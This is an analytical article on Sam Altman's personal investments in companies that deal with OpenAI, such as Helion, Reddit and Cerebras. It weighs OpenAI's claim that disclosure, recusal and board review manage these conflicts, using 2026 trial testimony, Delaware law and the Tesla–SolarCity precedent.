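# OpenAI's defence that recusal and board review handle Sam Altman's investments

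## What does Altman own, in OpenAI and outside it?

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and he personally invests in many other companies, several of which do business with OpenAI. OpenAI's defence is that Altman recuses himself from decisions in which he has a personal interest, and that the board reviews those deals. The company has said roughly this since at least December 2023, when a spokeswoman told Fortune (2023) that he "adheres to a process for managing potential conflicts of interest". Altman made the same defence when he testified in May 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, had brought over its change from charity to business. How much these safeguards have to cover depends on what Altman owns, which has emerged slowly and is still only partly public.

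Someone has a conflict of interest when they could gain personally from a decision they make for an organisation, even if they do nothing wrong. A chief executive who owns part of a supplier has a conflict even when that supplier makes the best offer. Ownership can be direct or indirect. Direct equity means shares, or similar rights, that a person holds in their own name or through an entity they control. An indirect stake is exposure to a company's value through a fund or firm that owns part of it. Someone with an indirect stake usually can't vote the shares or decide when to sell them, but still gains when the company's value rises.

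### Why the chief executive took no shares

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, under the nonprofit board's control, so that it could raise money from investors and offer staff something like startup equity. Directors with a financial stake in the subsidiary might favour payouts over the charity's mission, so OpenAI (2019) announced that only a minority of directors could hold such stakes at one time. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

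Altman's main stated reason for taking no stake in OpenAI is that "our board needed to be a majority of disinterested directors," as he told a podcast in May 2024, according to Swell AI's *Transcript for In conversation with Sam Altman*. The explanation mostly holds up, although the rule did not prevent him from holding a stake in March 2019. The board then had eight members, and only three were employees (Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever), so all three could have held stakes and still been a minority. By November 2023 the same three made up half of a six-member board, so a stake for Altman would have broken the rule if Brockman and Sutskever both held stakes at that point. OpenAI did not spell out in 2019 whether a holding through somebody else's fund counted as a financial stake.

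OpenAI has since reorganised, but the nonprofit (now the OpenAI Foundation) still controls the for-profit (now OpenAI Group) and appoints its directors, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. When the reorganisation closed in October 2025, the Foundation owned 26% of the Group, Microsoft roughly 27%, and investors and current and former employees the remaining 47%. Altman sits on the Foundation's board and has no direct equity in the Group.

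### "I have no equity in OpenAI"

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified about AI regulation before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, asked him, "You make a lot of money. Do you?" According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman replied, "I get paid enough for health insurance. I have no equity in OpenAI." Kennedy told him that he needed a lawyer or an agent, and Altman answered that he did his job because he loved it.

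Three years later, on 12 May 2026, Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned Altman about that answer in a federal court in Oakland. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Altman confirmed under oath that he has an indirect stake in OpenAI through Y Combinator, a startup incubator that owns part of the company and that he ran when he co-founded OpenAI. According to the news site AIChief, which has the fullest account of the exchange, he is a limited partner in a Y Combinator fund, meaning that he invests in it but has no role in running it. He conceded that he had not mentioned this to the Senate, but said people understand what it means to be "a passive owner of many venture funds". Molo asked whether he had thought Kennedy was "a very sophisticated investor".

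In a brief that Tech Brew quotes, Altman's lawyers later complained of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations" in the cross-examination. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Those claims were about charitable trust and unjust enrichment, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the Senate answer was fair.

The answer was accurate about direct equity. Altman also held none of the profit-participation units that OpenAI gave some employees in place of shares, a company spokesman, Steve Sharpe, told Massa and Galpotthawela (2024) in *OpenAI’s $86 billion valuation isn’t even part of Sam Altman’s fortune*. According to Robison (2023), in *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI*, Altman acknowledged the Y Combinator link to the New York Times in March 2023, two months before the hearing, and again on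 stage in June, and called what he stood to gain from it "immaterial". These acknowledgements make it unlikely that he planned to conceal the link.

But Kennedy had asked whether Altman made a lot of money, and Altman was the one who brought up equity. A listener who doesn't invest for a living would conclude that OpenAI's success could not make Altman richer, and Kennedy's reply suggests that he did. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who testified at the same hearing, wrote in December 2023 that the statement was "only half the truth" and that Altman should have disclosed the indirect stake.

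Nobody has published the size of Altman's share of the fund. The technology blogger John Gruber (2026) reports from one unnamed source that Y Combinator owns about 0.6% of OpenAI, which is worth a little over $5 billion at the company's valuation of $852 billion. Only an unknown part of that is Altman's. At the $27 billion valuation of mid-2023, the same 0.6% would have been worth about $160 million, though Y Combinator's percentage may have been higher then, since new share issues dilute existing holders. If Altman were entitled to, say, one per cent of Y Combinator's holding, his interest would have been worth around $1.6 million when he spoke to the Senate and around $51 million now. So "immaterial" was a defensible word for a very rich man to use in 2023, but it may no longer be. It is also unclear from his phrase "many venture funds" whether any of the others hold OpenAI shares.

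Altman's answer to Kennedy left out a bigger financial interest than Y Combinator. By the time of the hearing he had put $375 million into Helion, a company trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion, and he later testified that he had asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with it. This doesn't contradict his statement "I have no equity in OpenAI", but he had a great deal of money invested in companies whose fortunes OpenAI's decisions could change.

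### The outside stakes

The best evidence on these is a document that Molo showed in court during the same cross-examination. It lists Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, with their fair market value on 31 December 2025. Reuters reported the contents in *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026), but did not give a figure for every company.

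| Company | Business | Altman's stake at 31 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy | Fusion power | $1.7 billion |
| Stripe | Financial software | $633 million |
| Retro Biosciences | Anti-ageing drugs | $258 million |
| Cerebras | AI chips | $3.2 million |
| Reddit | Online discussion forums | None; sold by the end of 2025 |
| Lattice (legally Degree) | Software for managing staff | No figure reported |
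| Humane | AI devices | No figure reported |
| Software Applications | AI software | No figure reported |
| Formation Bio (formerly Trialspark) | AI-assisted drug development | No figure reported |

The four reported values add up to about $2.6 billion, and Helion makes up roughly two-thirds of that. Altman confirmed in court that he owns about a third of Helion. GeekWire values his stake at $1.65 billion, slightly less than the figure used in that total. Helion has no revenue, so its value depends on what private investors think a working fusion plant would be worth and how likely they think one is. A large customer signing up could quickly change both estimates. This makes Altman's Helion stake more sensitive to OpenAI's choices than his stake in Stripe, an established business with plenty of other customers.

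By contrast, Altman's stake in the chip maker Cerebras was worth only $3.2 million. Molo asked him about a $10 billion computing deal between Cerebras and OpenAI, but even doubling the value of his stake would barely change a fortune of this size. How much a deal might tempt Altman depends on how far it could change the value of what he owns, so the size of the deal is a poor guide.

The exhibit shows Altman's holdings at the end of 2025 and counts Reddit as zero. But his Reddit holdings were worth over $600 million when its shares began trading in 2024, according to Reuters, and Reddit signed a content agreement with OpenAI that year. The exhibit also leaves out every company that had not yet done business with OpenAI. One of these is Stoke Space, a rocket maker that Altman partly owns through his family office. GeekWire, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that he approached the company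 in the summer of 2025 about putting data centres in space with OpenAI.

Altman's full portfolio is far larger than nine companies. The Information counted around 400 investments in July 2023, many of them made through Hydrazine Capital, a venture firm he founded that also invests other people's money, and Apollo Projects, a fund he started with his two brothers. Other people at OpenAI also have a share in some of these investments. Brockman, OpenAI's president, holds stakes in two startups that Altman backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund. This emerged at the trial, according to a letter that the House Oversight Committee (2026) sent to Altman that month. If Altman recuses himself from a decision and Brockman does not, the person deciding may still gain from Altman's investments.

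Outside estimates of the portfolio's value differ in both method and result. In March 2024, Massa and Galpotthawela used regulatory filings and Bloomberg's own estimates to calculate that Altman was worth at least $2 billion, including $1.2 billion in the Hydrazine funds and $434 million in Apollo. The Wall Street Journal's estimate later that year was at least $2.8 billion, and Forbes put his fortune at $4 billion by the time of the trial. These figures are probably all low, or at least incomplete, because private companies don't have to disclose who owns them. Bloomberg left out his stake in Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, for that reason.

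The Wall Street Journal has reported that Altman pledged startup shares as collateral for a line of credit at JPMorgan, and that he borrows against it to invest in other companies. An investor in private companies normally can't benefit from a higher valuation until a sale or a stock-market listing. Someone who borrows against the shares may benefit sooner, since a lender will generally advance more against collateral that is worth more. If the shares fall in value, the lender can ask for more collateral or for its money back. The terms of Altman's credit line aren't public, so it's unclear how strong either pressure is. Still, the borrowing makes it less likely that he can ignore the value of these holdings while running OpenAI.

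### What the 2023 board did not know

OpenAI's directors fired Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". He returned within five days, after employees protested. Former directors testified at the trial about a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, while Altman told the jury the episode was due to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

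Altman's investments were one of the directors' concerns. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2026 that the directors were troubled by how "little they knew" about his personal investments, and that his failure to disclose them made it impossible to see how he might gain from deals he pursued for OpenAI. The House Oversight Committee repeated these passages in its letter, but it was quoting the newspaper, so the letter adds no further support. A month after the firing, OpenAI told Fortune that Altman "maintains transparency with the board about his occasional investments". "Occasional" is an odd description of some 400 investments. Most of the directors who had complained were also gone by then. Altman may have been transparent with their successors, who set up an audit committee to review such conflicts, but that would not answer the original complaint. Altman went further in court,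 saying that his conflicts were fully disclosed, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

The most concrete example is the OpenAI Startup Fund, which raised $175 million to invest in young AI companies. Massa and Galpotthawela found filings that showed Altman with more than 75% of the fund, which OpenAI did not own despite its name. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove him, said in 2024 that he had never told the board he owned it. OpenAI replied that the ownership was a formality. It said that putting the fund in Altman's name had been the quickest way to get started, that he had invested none of his own money, and that he would not profit from its gains. In the spring of 2024 the company replaced him as owner and manager with Ian Hathaway, a partner in the fund since its launch in 2021. In a statement that Quartz reprinted, it called the original set-up "a temporary arrangement"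 with no "financial interest from Sam".

The spokesman's account is possible, since legal title to a fund and the right to its profits can belong to different people, and it is specific enough that giving a false version would be risky. It answers the charge that Altman was enriching himself through the fund, but not Toner's charge that the directors had not been told. Whoever controls a fund helps choose which startups get its money. Altman has stakes in hundreds of startups, so his board would want to know he had that power even if he made no money from the fund.

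## What safeguards does OpenAI say it has, and what would make them sufficient?

The directors who took over after Altman was fired in 2023 say he has been open with them about his investments. Bret Taylor, who has chaired the board since Altman's return, told The Wall Street Journal in June 2024 that Altman had "consistently followed policies". Testifying in the Musk trial on 11 May 2026, Taylor called him "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his involvement in other companies, according to Wegmann, Ramkumar and Jin (2026), in *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*. Altman testified the next day that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself from transactions as appropriate, The Mendocino Voice reports.

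The testimony deserves more weight than the press statement, because Taylor is in a position to know what Altman disclosed and lying about it under oath would be a crime. But he was defending the company he chairs, and he joined the board only in November 2023, so he can't vouch for what Altman told the directors before that.

The reasoning behind the defence is mostly sound. Altman used to run Y Combinator and has stakes in hundreds of startups, and a company as large as OpenAI will inevitably do business with some of them. Banning such deals could hurt OpenAI. For example, it couldn't use Stripe's payment software, even if Stripe made the best offer, because Altman bought shares in Stripe before OpenAI existed. If he discloses the stake, directors with nothing to gain can compare the deal with the alternatives and approve it when it is good for OpenAI.

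A board can also restrict what the executive owns, which leaves the company free to deal with anyone. The Wall Street Journal notes that boards of public companies typically bar top executives from taking significant stakes in outside ventures. Some of Altman's conflicts can be removed by selling, as he had done with his Reddit shares by the end of 2025. Selling shares in private companies can be slow and costly, which is a fair objection to making him sell everything. His stake in Helion, the largest of these conflicts, dates back to his Y Combinator years, but he added $375 million to it in 2021, two years after he became OpenAI's chief executive.

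### What OpenAI has put in place

In March 2024 the law firm WilmerHale finished a review of Altman's firing, after reading more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people. OpenAI announced at the same time that it was "strengthening" its conflict-of-interest policy, adopting new governance guidelines, opening an anonymous whistleblower hotline and adding board committees. It did not publish the policy, and the only new committee it named was one for mission and strategy. Outsiders know about the audit committee mainly from The Wall Street Journal's reporting.

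Taylor and Larry Summers, then also a director, cited the outside review when they rejected accusations from two former directors later in 2024, according to The Decoder. The review is weak support for OpenAI's handling of Altman's investments. OpenAI's published summary attributes the firing to a breakdown of trust and does not mention the investments, so outsiders can't tell whether WilmerHale examined them.

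The safeguards gained some legal force in October 2025, when OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its reorganisation. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires "robust" conflict-of-interest policies, but doesn't define "robust" or quote any of the policies' text. The for-profit must have a board with a majority of independent directors and an Audit & Risk committee made up entirely of them. Directors who sit on both the nonprofit and for-profit boards must take annual training on their duties. California can take a dispute over these terms to court, so OpenAI can no longer quietly drop its conflict-of-interest policies. Delaware secured similar terms. According to Delaware News (2025), its attorney general, Kathy Jennings, concentrated on keeping investors' financial interests from diluting the safety mission, which is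 a different problem from a chief executive's stakes in suppliers.

American charities must state in their annual tax returns whether they have a written conflict-of-interest policy, but they don't have to attach it. OpenAI used to state in its returns that the public could see its conflict rules on request. WIRED magazine reported in January 2024 that when it asked for them, OpenAI declined to share them and said its practice had changed.

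In April 2026 Business Today (2026) reported that OpenAI had never published details of the policy or the audit committee. The trial a month later produced a list of Altman's holdings and sworn accounts of his recusals, but apparently not the policy. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's reorganisation, drew on the trial transcript for a review that September and found the details still undisclosed. It also found no public confirmation that the committees California required exist, or of who sits on them. The coalition rated OpenAI's compliance on this point "uncertain", which seems right. Private companies often keep such policies internal, and the text may be good. But OpenAI is asking the public to accept the policy as an answer to a public concern without publishing it.

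### What Altman means by recusal

Altman's testimony is the best available guide to how recusal works in practice. When Musk's lawyer, Molo, asked him what recusal had meant in OpenAI's dealings with Helion, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", according to GeekWire.

Altman's definition of recusal leaves out most of the work that goes into a deal. Someone has to propose it, vouch for the other company and negotiate the price. After the contract is signed, someone has to judge whether the supplier is delivering and whether to renew. Under that definition, Altman could do all of this in a deal with a company he partly owns and still truthfully say he had recused himself.

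The early stages matter because directors can only choose among the options that reach them. If Altman suggests a supplier and tells his staff that its technology is about to work, the board may later approve a reasonable-looking contract without seeing a better one. He also influences what OpenAI looks for. He acknowledged in court that "a huge percentage" of his time goes into securing energy and computing power, and it is hard to see how a chief executive could recuse himself from deciding what the company needs.

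One argument for the narrow definition is that Altman may know more about a company he has backed for years than anyone else at OpenAI, and shutting him out completely would waste that knowledge. He testified that the board asked him to take part in talks with Reddit because he had the most context. He also gave the definition in a short answer under hostile questioning, and the written policy may require more. Wegmann and colleagues report that he stayed out of recent discussions about a Helion deal, which goes beyond abstaining from the final approval. But if the scope of his recusal changes from deal to deal, readers learn very little from the statement that he "recused himself".

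### What would be enough

For disclosure, recusal and board review to protect OpenAI, four conditions need to hold:

- The directors know what Altman owns, how much the deal could add to its value, and what part he has played in the deal.
- Altman stays out of every stage, including the proposal and the negotiation.
- The people who decide have no stake in the deal and don't depend on Altman.
- There is a record of all this that somebody outside the company can check.

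Taylor's testimony is evidence that the disclosure condition has been met, at least since late 2023. By Altman's own account, the recusal condition was not met for Helion.

The law sets weaker requirements for recusal than this list does. OpenAI's for-profit is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware rewrote its rules on conflicted deals in March 2025. A court can't block a deal or award damages over a director's or officer's personal interest in it if a majority of the disinterested directors knew the material facts and approved the deal in good faith and without gross negligence. If most of the board has a conflict, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve the deal or recommend it. A deal is also protected if disinterested shareholders approve it, or if it is fair to the company.

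The material facts include any part the interested person played in initiating, negotiating or approving the deal. So Delaware law allows Altman to propose a deal with his own company, and even to negotiate it, provided the directors know he did. His narrow version of recusal may be entirely lawful, but it depends heavily on disclosure, because the directors need to know about his conversations as well as his shares.

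Federal securities rules focus more on public disclosure. A listed company must report each transaction above $120,000 in which a director or executive has a material interest, and give the approximate dollar value of that interest. It must also describe its policy for reviewing such transactions and identify any that bypassed it. A company going public must disclose three years of these transactions. OpenAI confidentially filed draft paperwork for a public offering in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), and several Republican state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine its filings closely. Companies that file confidentially must publish the documents at least 15 days before they start marketing the shares to investors.

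A stock-market listing would therefore help a lot in meeting the condition about records, but some deals could still go unreported. Under the rule, an interest generally isn't material if it comes only from owning less than 10% of the other company. OpenAI would have to report its deals with Helion, of which Altman owns about a third. It probably would not have to report its deals with Stripe. His stake there was worth $633 million, but investors value Stripe at more than $100 billion, which puts the stake far below 10%.

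### Tesla and SolarCity

The best-known court test of a partial recusal involves Musk. In 2016 Tesla agreed to buy SolarCity, a solar-panel company that was running short of cash, for about $2.6 billion in Tesla shares. Musk ran Tesla, chaired SolarCity and owned about 22% of each, and two of his cousins managed SolarCity. He withdrew from some of the Tesla board's discussions and from its vote. But he had repeatedly pitched the purchase to the directors before they agreed to pursue it, and he discussed it with Tesla's bankers during the process. The board never set up an independent committee to negotiate. Some Tesla shareholders sued, arguing that he had used Tesla to bail out SolarCity.

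Vice Chancellor Joseph Slights ruled for Musk in April 2022, after an eleven-day trial. He found that Musk had been "more involved in the process than a conflicted fiduciary should be" (a fiduciary has a legal duty to put another party's interests first), but that Tesla had paid a fair price. Robyn Denholm, an independent director, had led the board's work, and the board had lowered its offer after the bankers learned how short of cash SolarCity was. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the ruling in June 2023.

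Altman pushed for a deal in which he had a large personal interest and recused himself only in part, yet OpenAI did not overpay. That partly supports the company's defence, and critics overstate their case when they treat every gap in his recusals as proof of a bad deal.

But the court could reach that conclusion only because it had a lot of evidence. SolarCity was publicly traded, so the court could compare Tesla's offer with a market price. Tesla's shareholders knew about Musk's stakes, and about 85% of the votes cast by shareholders without a conflict were for the deal. The judge also had internal emails and sworn testimony from the people involved. Helion has no market price and no revenue, and outsiders have seen very little of how OpenAI's board assessed it. Musk's incentives were also more balanced than Altman's. For each dollar that Tesla overpaid, Musk stood to lose about 22 cents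 as a Tesla shareholder and gain about 22 cents as a SolarCity shareholder. Altman owns no OpenAI shares directly, so he would bear almost none of the cost if OpenAI overpaid one of his companies.

Slights also thought Tesla's directors could probably have avoided the lawsuit by adopting clearer protections at the start. An independent committee that negotiated without Musk would have cost Tesla very little compared with the lawsuit.

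### How independent are the people who decide?

Altman sits on OpenAI's board and runs both the nonprofit and the for-profit. At the trial, Molo asked Altman whether he could fire himself if he stepped out of line, and Altman eventually replied, "I have no present intent of doing so." Chief executives commonly have board seats, as Altman pointed out, and he can leave the room when the board discusses his investments. It is harder to ensure that the remaining directors feel free to refuse him.

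Altman had a say in who some of OpenAI's directors were. Molo produced text messages from the weekend after the firing in which Altman, Taylor and Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, discussed candidates, including Taylor, for a new board that all three would accept, according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*. Altman testified that he would not return unless the old directors left and he was reassured that the new board would be "stable" and "would work with me". He also said that the board that fired him formally appointed the new members.

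The episode matters less than it did. Adam D'Angelo, who voted to fire Altman, has stayed on the board, and he and Taylor are the only current directors besides Altman who were part of that settlement. Several later directors built their careers well away from Altman. Nicole Seligman, for instance, was Sony's general counsel and before that a litigator who advised President Clinton, according to *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024).

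Some directors have business reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI's management. Not For Private Gain counted five besides Altman in September 2026:

| Director | Tie to OpenAI or its market |
|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion data-centre fund |
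| David Vélez | Runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Runs BNY, an OpenAI customer |

None of these ties gives a director a reason to want OpenAI to overpay Helion. A bank that uses ChatGPT, for example, would gain nothing from that. But a director whose company depends on OpenAI's technology may be reluctant to antagonise its chief executive, and outsiders can't measure how much that matters. D'Angelo's position is more awkward when OpenAI deals with the chip maker Cerebras. He holds shares in it, as do Altman and Brockman, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website that tracks the 2025 agreements. Unless his holding is trivial, he is not an independent director for any deal with Cerebras.

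Taylor, like Altman, relies on recusal to handle his own conflict. When he launched Sierra in February 2024, he promised to recuse himself wherever its business might overlap with OpenAI's, Fortune (2024) reported. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist, had dealt with the same problem a year earlier by leaving OpenAI's board. Under the California agreement, the for-profit's board decides which of its members are independent, and OpenAI has not published the standard it uses.

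OpenAI could still assemble an independent committee. When the coalition made its count, three of the for-profit's nine directors had no commercial tie on its list: Seligman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann and Paul Nakasone. That is one more than Delaware requires when most of a board has a conflict. If these three review Altman's deals, this condition is much closer to being met than the critics suggest, and OpenAI could settle the matter by naming the committee's members.

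The staff are a weaker point. Directors meet occasionally and rely on employees to find suppliers, analyse the finances and negotiate, and those employees ultimately work for Altman. An employee who thinks one of his companies is a poor choice has to argue against their boss's financial interest. The whistleblower hotline may help with outright misconduct, but it is poorly suited to mild doubts about a supplier.

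Handing a deal to Brockman doesn't fully solve this, because he could profit from some of the same deals through his share of Altman's family fund and his stakes in Altman-backed startups. But Reuters reported that his stake in OpenAI is worth nearly $30 billion, so he would usually lose far more from a decision that damaged OpenAI than he could gain through Altman's companies. That makes a deliberate favour to Altman unlikely, but a board that relied on Brockman's recommendation would still need to know about both sets of holdings.

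### What Congress asked for

On 8 May 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman to request much of what is missing from the public record. He asked for a briefing from whichever senior OpenAI officer oversees the audit committee, all documents about that committee, and every conflict-of-interest policy for directors and officers, going back to 2015. The deadline was 22 May.

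The letter was a request, not a subpoena, and arrived during Musk's trial. Wegmann and colleagues note that Comer had supported Musk's work for the Trump administration, and that Musk's critics accuse him and other rivals of trying to turn regulators against OpenAI. The timing is a reason to be wary of the committee's motives, but any neutral reviewer would want to see the documents it asked for.

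OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the letter, Wieder reports in *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts*. It may have answered the committee privately since then. But the text of the policy was still not public when Not For Private Gain carried out its review in September, and *OpenAI Report Card* was still citing the investigation in the autumn without mentioning any reply or findings.

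## What happened in the deals with companies Altman had invested in?

OpenAI hasn't published its conflict policy, so the best available test of the safeguards is how it handled deals with companies Altman partly owned. Altman testified in May 2026 that he recuses himself from any related-party transaction (a deal between OpenAI and a company tied to one of its leaders) and lets the boards decide, according to The Verge's trial coverage (Lopatto and Field, 2026).

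The evidence on individual deals is uneven. OpenAI published a notice about the Reddit deal, and Altman later answered questions about it under oath. He also testified about Helion, but most of what outsiders know about the 2026 Helion proposal comes from a Wall Street Journal report published that April, which relied heavily on unnamed sources.

### Reddit

OpenAI and Reddit announced their partnership on 16 May 2024. OpenAI got real-time access to Reddit's posts for use in ChatGPT, and Reddit could build features on OpenAI's models. GeekWire puts the value of the data deal at $200 million. *The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI's Sam Altman Rich* (Jin, Dotan and Hagey, 2024) reports that Altman and entities he controlled owned 7.6% of Reddit at the time, making him its third-largest outside shareholder. Reddit's shares rose 10% after the announcement, which raised the value of his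 stake by $69 million to $754 million.

OpenAI (2024) disclosed at the end of the announcement that Altman was a Reddit shareholder. It described the deal as "led by OpenAI's COO and approved by its independent Board of Directors". The chief operating officer (COO) was Brad Lightcap. "Independent" must refer to the other directors, since Altman had rejoined the board two months earlier.

Two years later Musk's lawyer, Molo, told Altman that he had an "obvious conflict" in leading the negotiations. Altman replied that the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action (presumably from Reddit, since OpenAI wanted its content), and that the board had asked him to take part. "We decided that the board would approve any final terms," he said, according to Reuters. He added that others had been in the room with him, and called the arrangement "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal".

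The notice and the testimony can both be true. Lightcap could have run the deal while Altman joined some of the talks, and the board has the final say in both accounts. The word "spearheading" came from a question by Molo, a lawyer, and so isn't evidence. But if Altman did lead the negotiations, OpenAI's notice was false.

Even on the more charitable version, the notice left out what readers most needed to know, that Altman, a large Reddit shareholder, had taken part in negotiating for OpenAI. Most people who read that the COO led the deal would have assumed that Altman stayed out of it. It is also generous to call what he described "standard". Someone who negotiates a deal and leaves the vote to others has abstained only from the vote, even if colleagues were present at the negotiations. Musk did something similar when Tesla bought SolarCity, and the judge thought he had been too involved.

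The directors' request helps Altman's case. If they knew about his stake and still wanted him there, they were entitled to make that decision. He had briefly run Reddit in 2014 and may well have been the person best able to settle a dispute with it. In that case, OpenAI's main failure was that it wasn't candid with the public.

The share price also shows a limit of board review. A $69 million gain on a 7.6% stake implies that Reddit's market value rose by about $900 million, several times what OpenAI was reportedly going to pay. Other news may have moved the price that day, but investors seem to have valued the association with OpenAI more than the payments. So most of Altman's gain probably came from the fact that there was a deal, and he would have had much of it even if the directors had negotiated lower payments. The deal may still have been good for OpenAI, since Google had signed its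 own deal for Reddit's content three months earlier and OpenAI also got rid of a legal threat.

### Helion before 2026

Altman was friends with Helion's founders and chaired its board from 2015. In late 2022, he proposed that OpenAI explore working with the company, and he testified that he also vouched for the deal to OpenAI's board, which would have to decide on it.

Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI director until 2023, described what is probably the same proposal in testimony reported in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. OpenAI would enter a large energy supply agreement with Helion, which had not shown that it could produce fusion power at scale. Altman and Brockman both had a financial interest in Helion. The board knew this, and neither man voted. But Zilis thought the proposal was "super out of left field" and a "major bet on a speculative technology", unlike the other deals the board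 had considered.

Zilis has children with Musk, so she had little reason to help Altman in this trial, which makes her more believable when she says that the interests were disclosed and that the two men didn't vote. Her testimony also limits the complaint that the 2023 board didn't know about Altman's investments. The directors may have known little about the other 400 or so, but they knew about the biggest one. It is less clear what they voted on, because the companies didn't sign an agreement until 2024.

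Jin and colleagues reported in June 2024 that OpenAI and Helion were discussing a deal for "vast quantities" of electricity, and that Altman had recused himself from the talks. This fits his later testimony that he had not signed the agreement and had been recused "on both sides". Staying out of the talks also goes further than the narrow definition of recusal he gave in court. WIRED reports that the agreement allows OpenAI to buy energy if Helion's technology works. OpenAI has not yet bought any.

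The 2024 deal is therefore a fairly good example of Altman recusing himself from negotiating a deal but not from proposing it. By the time he stepped out, he had already told OpenAI's directors, as their chief executive, that Helion was a good bet. It would be useful to know whether anyone asked another energy supplier the same questions.

### The $500 million proposal

Helion planned for its seventh prototype, Polaris, to generate net power in 2024. It missed that target and did not release a new timeline, according to Wallstreetcn's *As OpenAI Plans IPO, Altman Reported to Push Company Investment* (2026), which summarises the Journal's April report. Helion was also running short of cash. Altman proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in a $1 billion funding round.

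The round would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, up from $5.4 billion, which would have greatly increased the paper value of Altman's stake. A more than sixfold increase after a missed deadline needed a very good explanation, such as Helion having solved a hard technical problem in the meantime, and neither company has given one publicly.

OpenAI employees who reviewed the proposal doubted that Helion's technology was viable, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026). Some avoided a Slack channel set up to discuss the investment because they feared their messages could become evidence in court. Their caution was reasonable because Musk was already suing OpenAI, but directors are less likely to hear about doubts that employees keep out of writing, and an outsider would later struggle to establish what the directors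 had known.

OpenAI decided not to invest in Helion, even though Altman runs OpenAI and had much of his fortune in Helion. This is the best evidence so far that OpenAI can refuse him something he wants, and it counts against the view that the safeguards are only for show. Without OpenAI, Helion cut its fundraising target to $250 million at a valuation of $15 billion, less than half of what Altman had proposed.

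It is less clear that board review stopped the proposal, because the reporting doesn't identify who made the decision. The audit committee may have examined and rejected it, or the finance staff may have stopped it earlier, while OpenAI was telling employees to cut back on side projects. If employees stopped it, the result depended on their willingness to turn down their boss's proposal, which is a weaker protection than review by a committee he can't fire.

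Critics mainly object that Altman's recusal came too late. He was recused from formal decisions on Helion and stayed out of recent discussions about a deal, but he was the one who proposed that OpenAI put half a billion dollars into the fusion company. Employees had to assess the proposal knowing that he wanted it and roughly what he stood to gain. If he had recused himself earlier, somebody else at OpenAI would have had to suggest the investment, and quite possibly nobody would have.

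All of this comes from the Journal's unnamed sources, but Helion's spokesperson told GeekWire that Altman had "recused himself from a potential deal between Helion and OpenAI". The spokesperson thus confirmed that there was a potential deal, but not its size or who proposed it.

### The power agreement

OpenAI still made a separate agreement with Helion, which gives it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's power by 2035, about the output of 25 Hoover Dams. This is probably the "second agreement" of March 2026 that Molo raised in court. Altman said he was aware of it but not familiar with its details. He also left Helion's board that March but kept his shares. The spokesperson said he left so that the companies could "explore future partnerships".

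The agreement gives OpenAI the right to buy power from Helion but doesn't oblige it to, so OpenAI probably loses little if Helion never builds a working plant and could get an enormous amount of power if Helion succeeds. A director with no stake in Helion could reasonably approve the agreement.

Helion benefited much sooner. It cited the contract to prospective investors, according to the Journal's sources. Those investors may have taken the contract as a sign of OpenAI's confidence, though OpenAI had just declined to buy Helion shares and some OpenAI staff doubted the technology. This probably harmed Helion's new investors rather than OpenAI, if it harmed anyone. OpenAI's board has no particular duty to protect those investors, so if it considers only whether a deal is good for OpenAI, it can approve one that also makes Altman richer.

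In June 2026 Helion raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion (Deutscher, *Fusion power startup Helion valued at $15.5B in $465M funding round*, 2026). That was nearly double the reduced target. Altman's stake was then worth at least $4.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion at the end of 2025, according to 新智元's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), an openly hostile Chinese article that draws on the Journal's later reporting.

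The OpenAI contract very likely contributed to this increase, but it is unclear by how much, and it would be wrong to attribute the whole gain to it. Helion had signed Microsoft as a customer in 2023, and the US government has since made plans to invest $175 million in the company, according to *USA går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag* (Stenlund, 2026), which cites the Financial Times.

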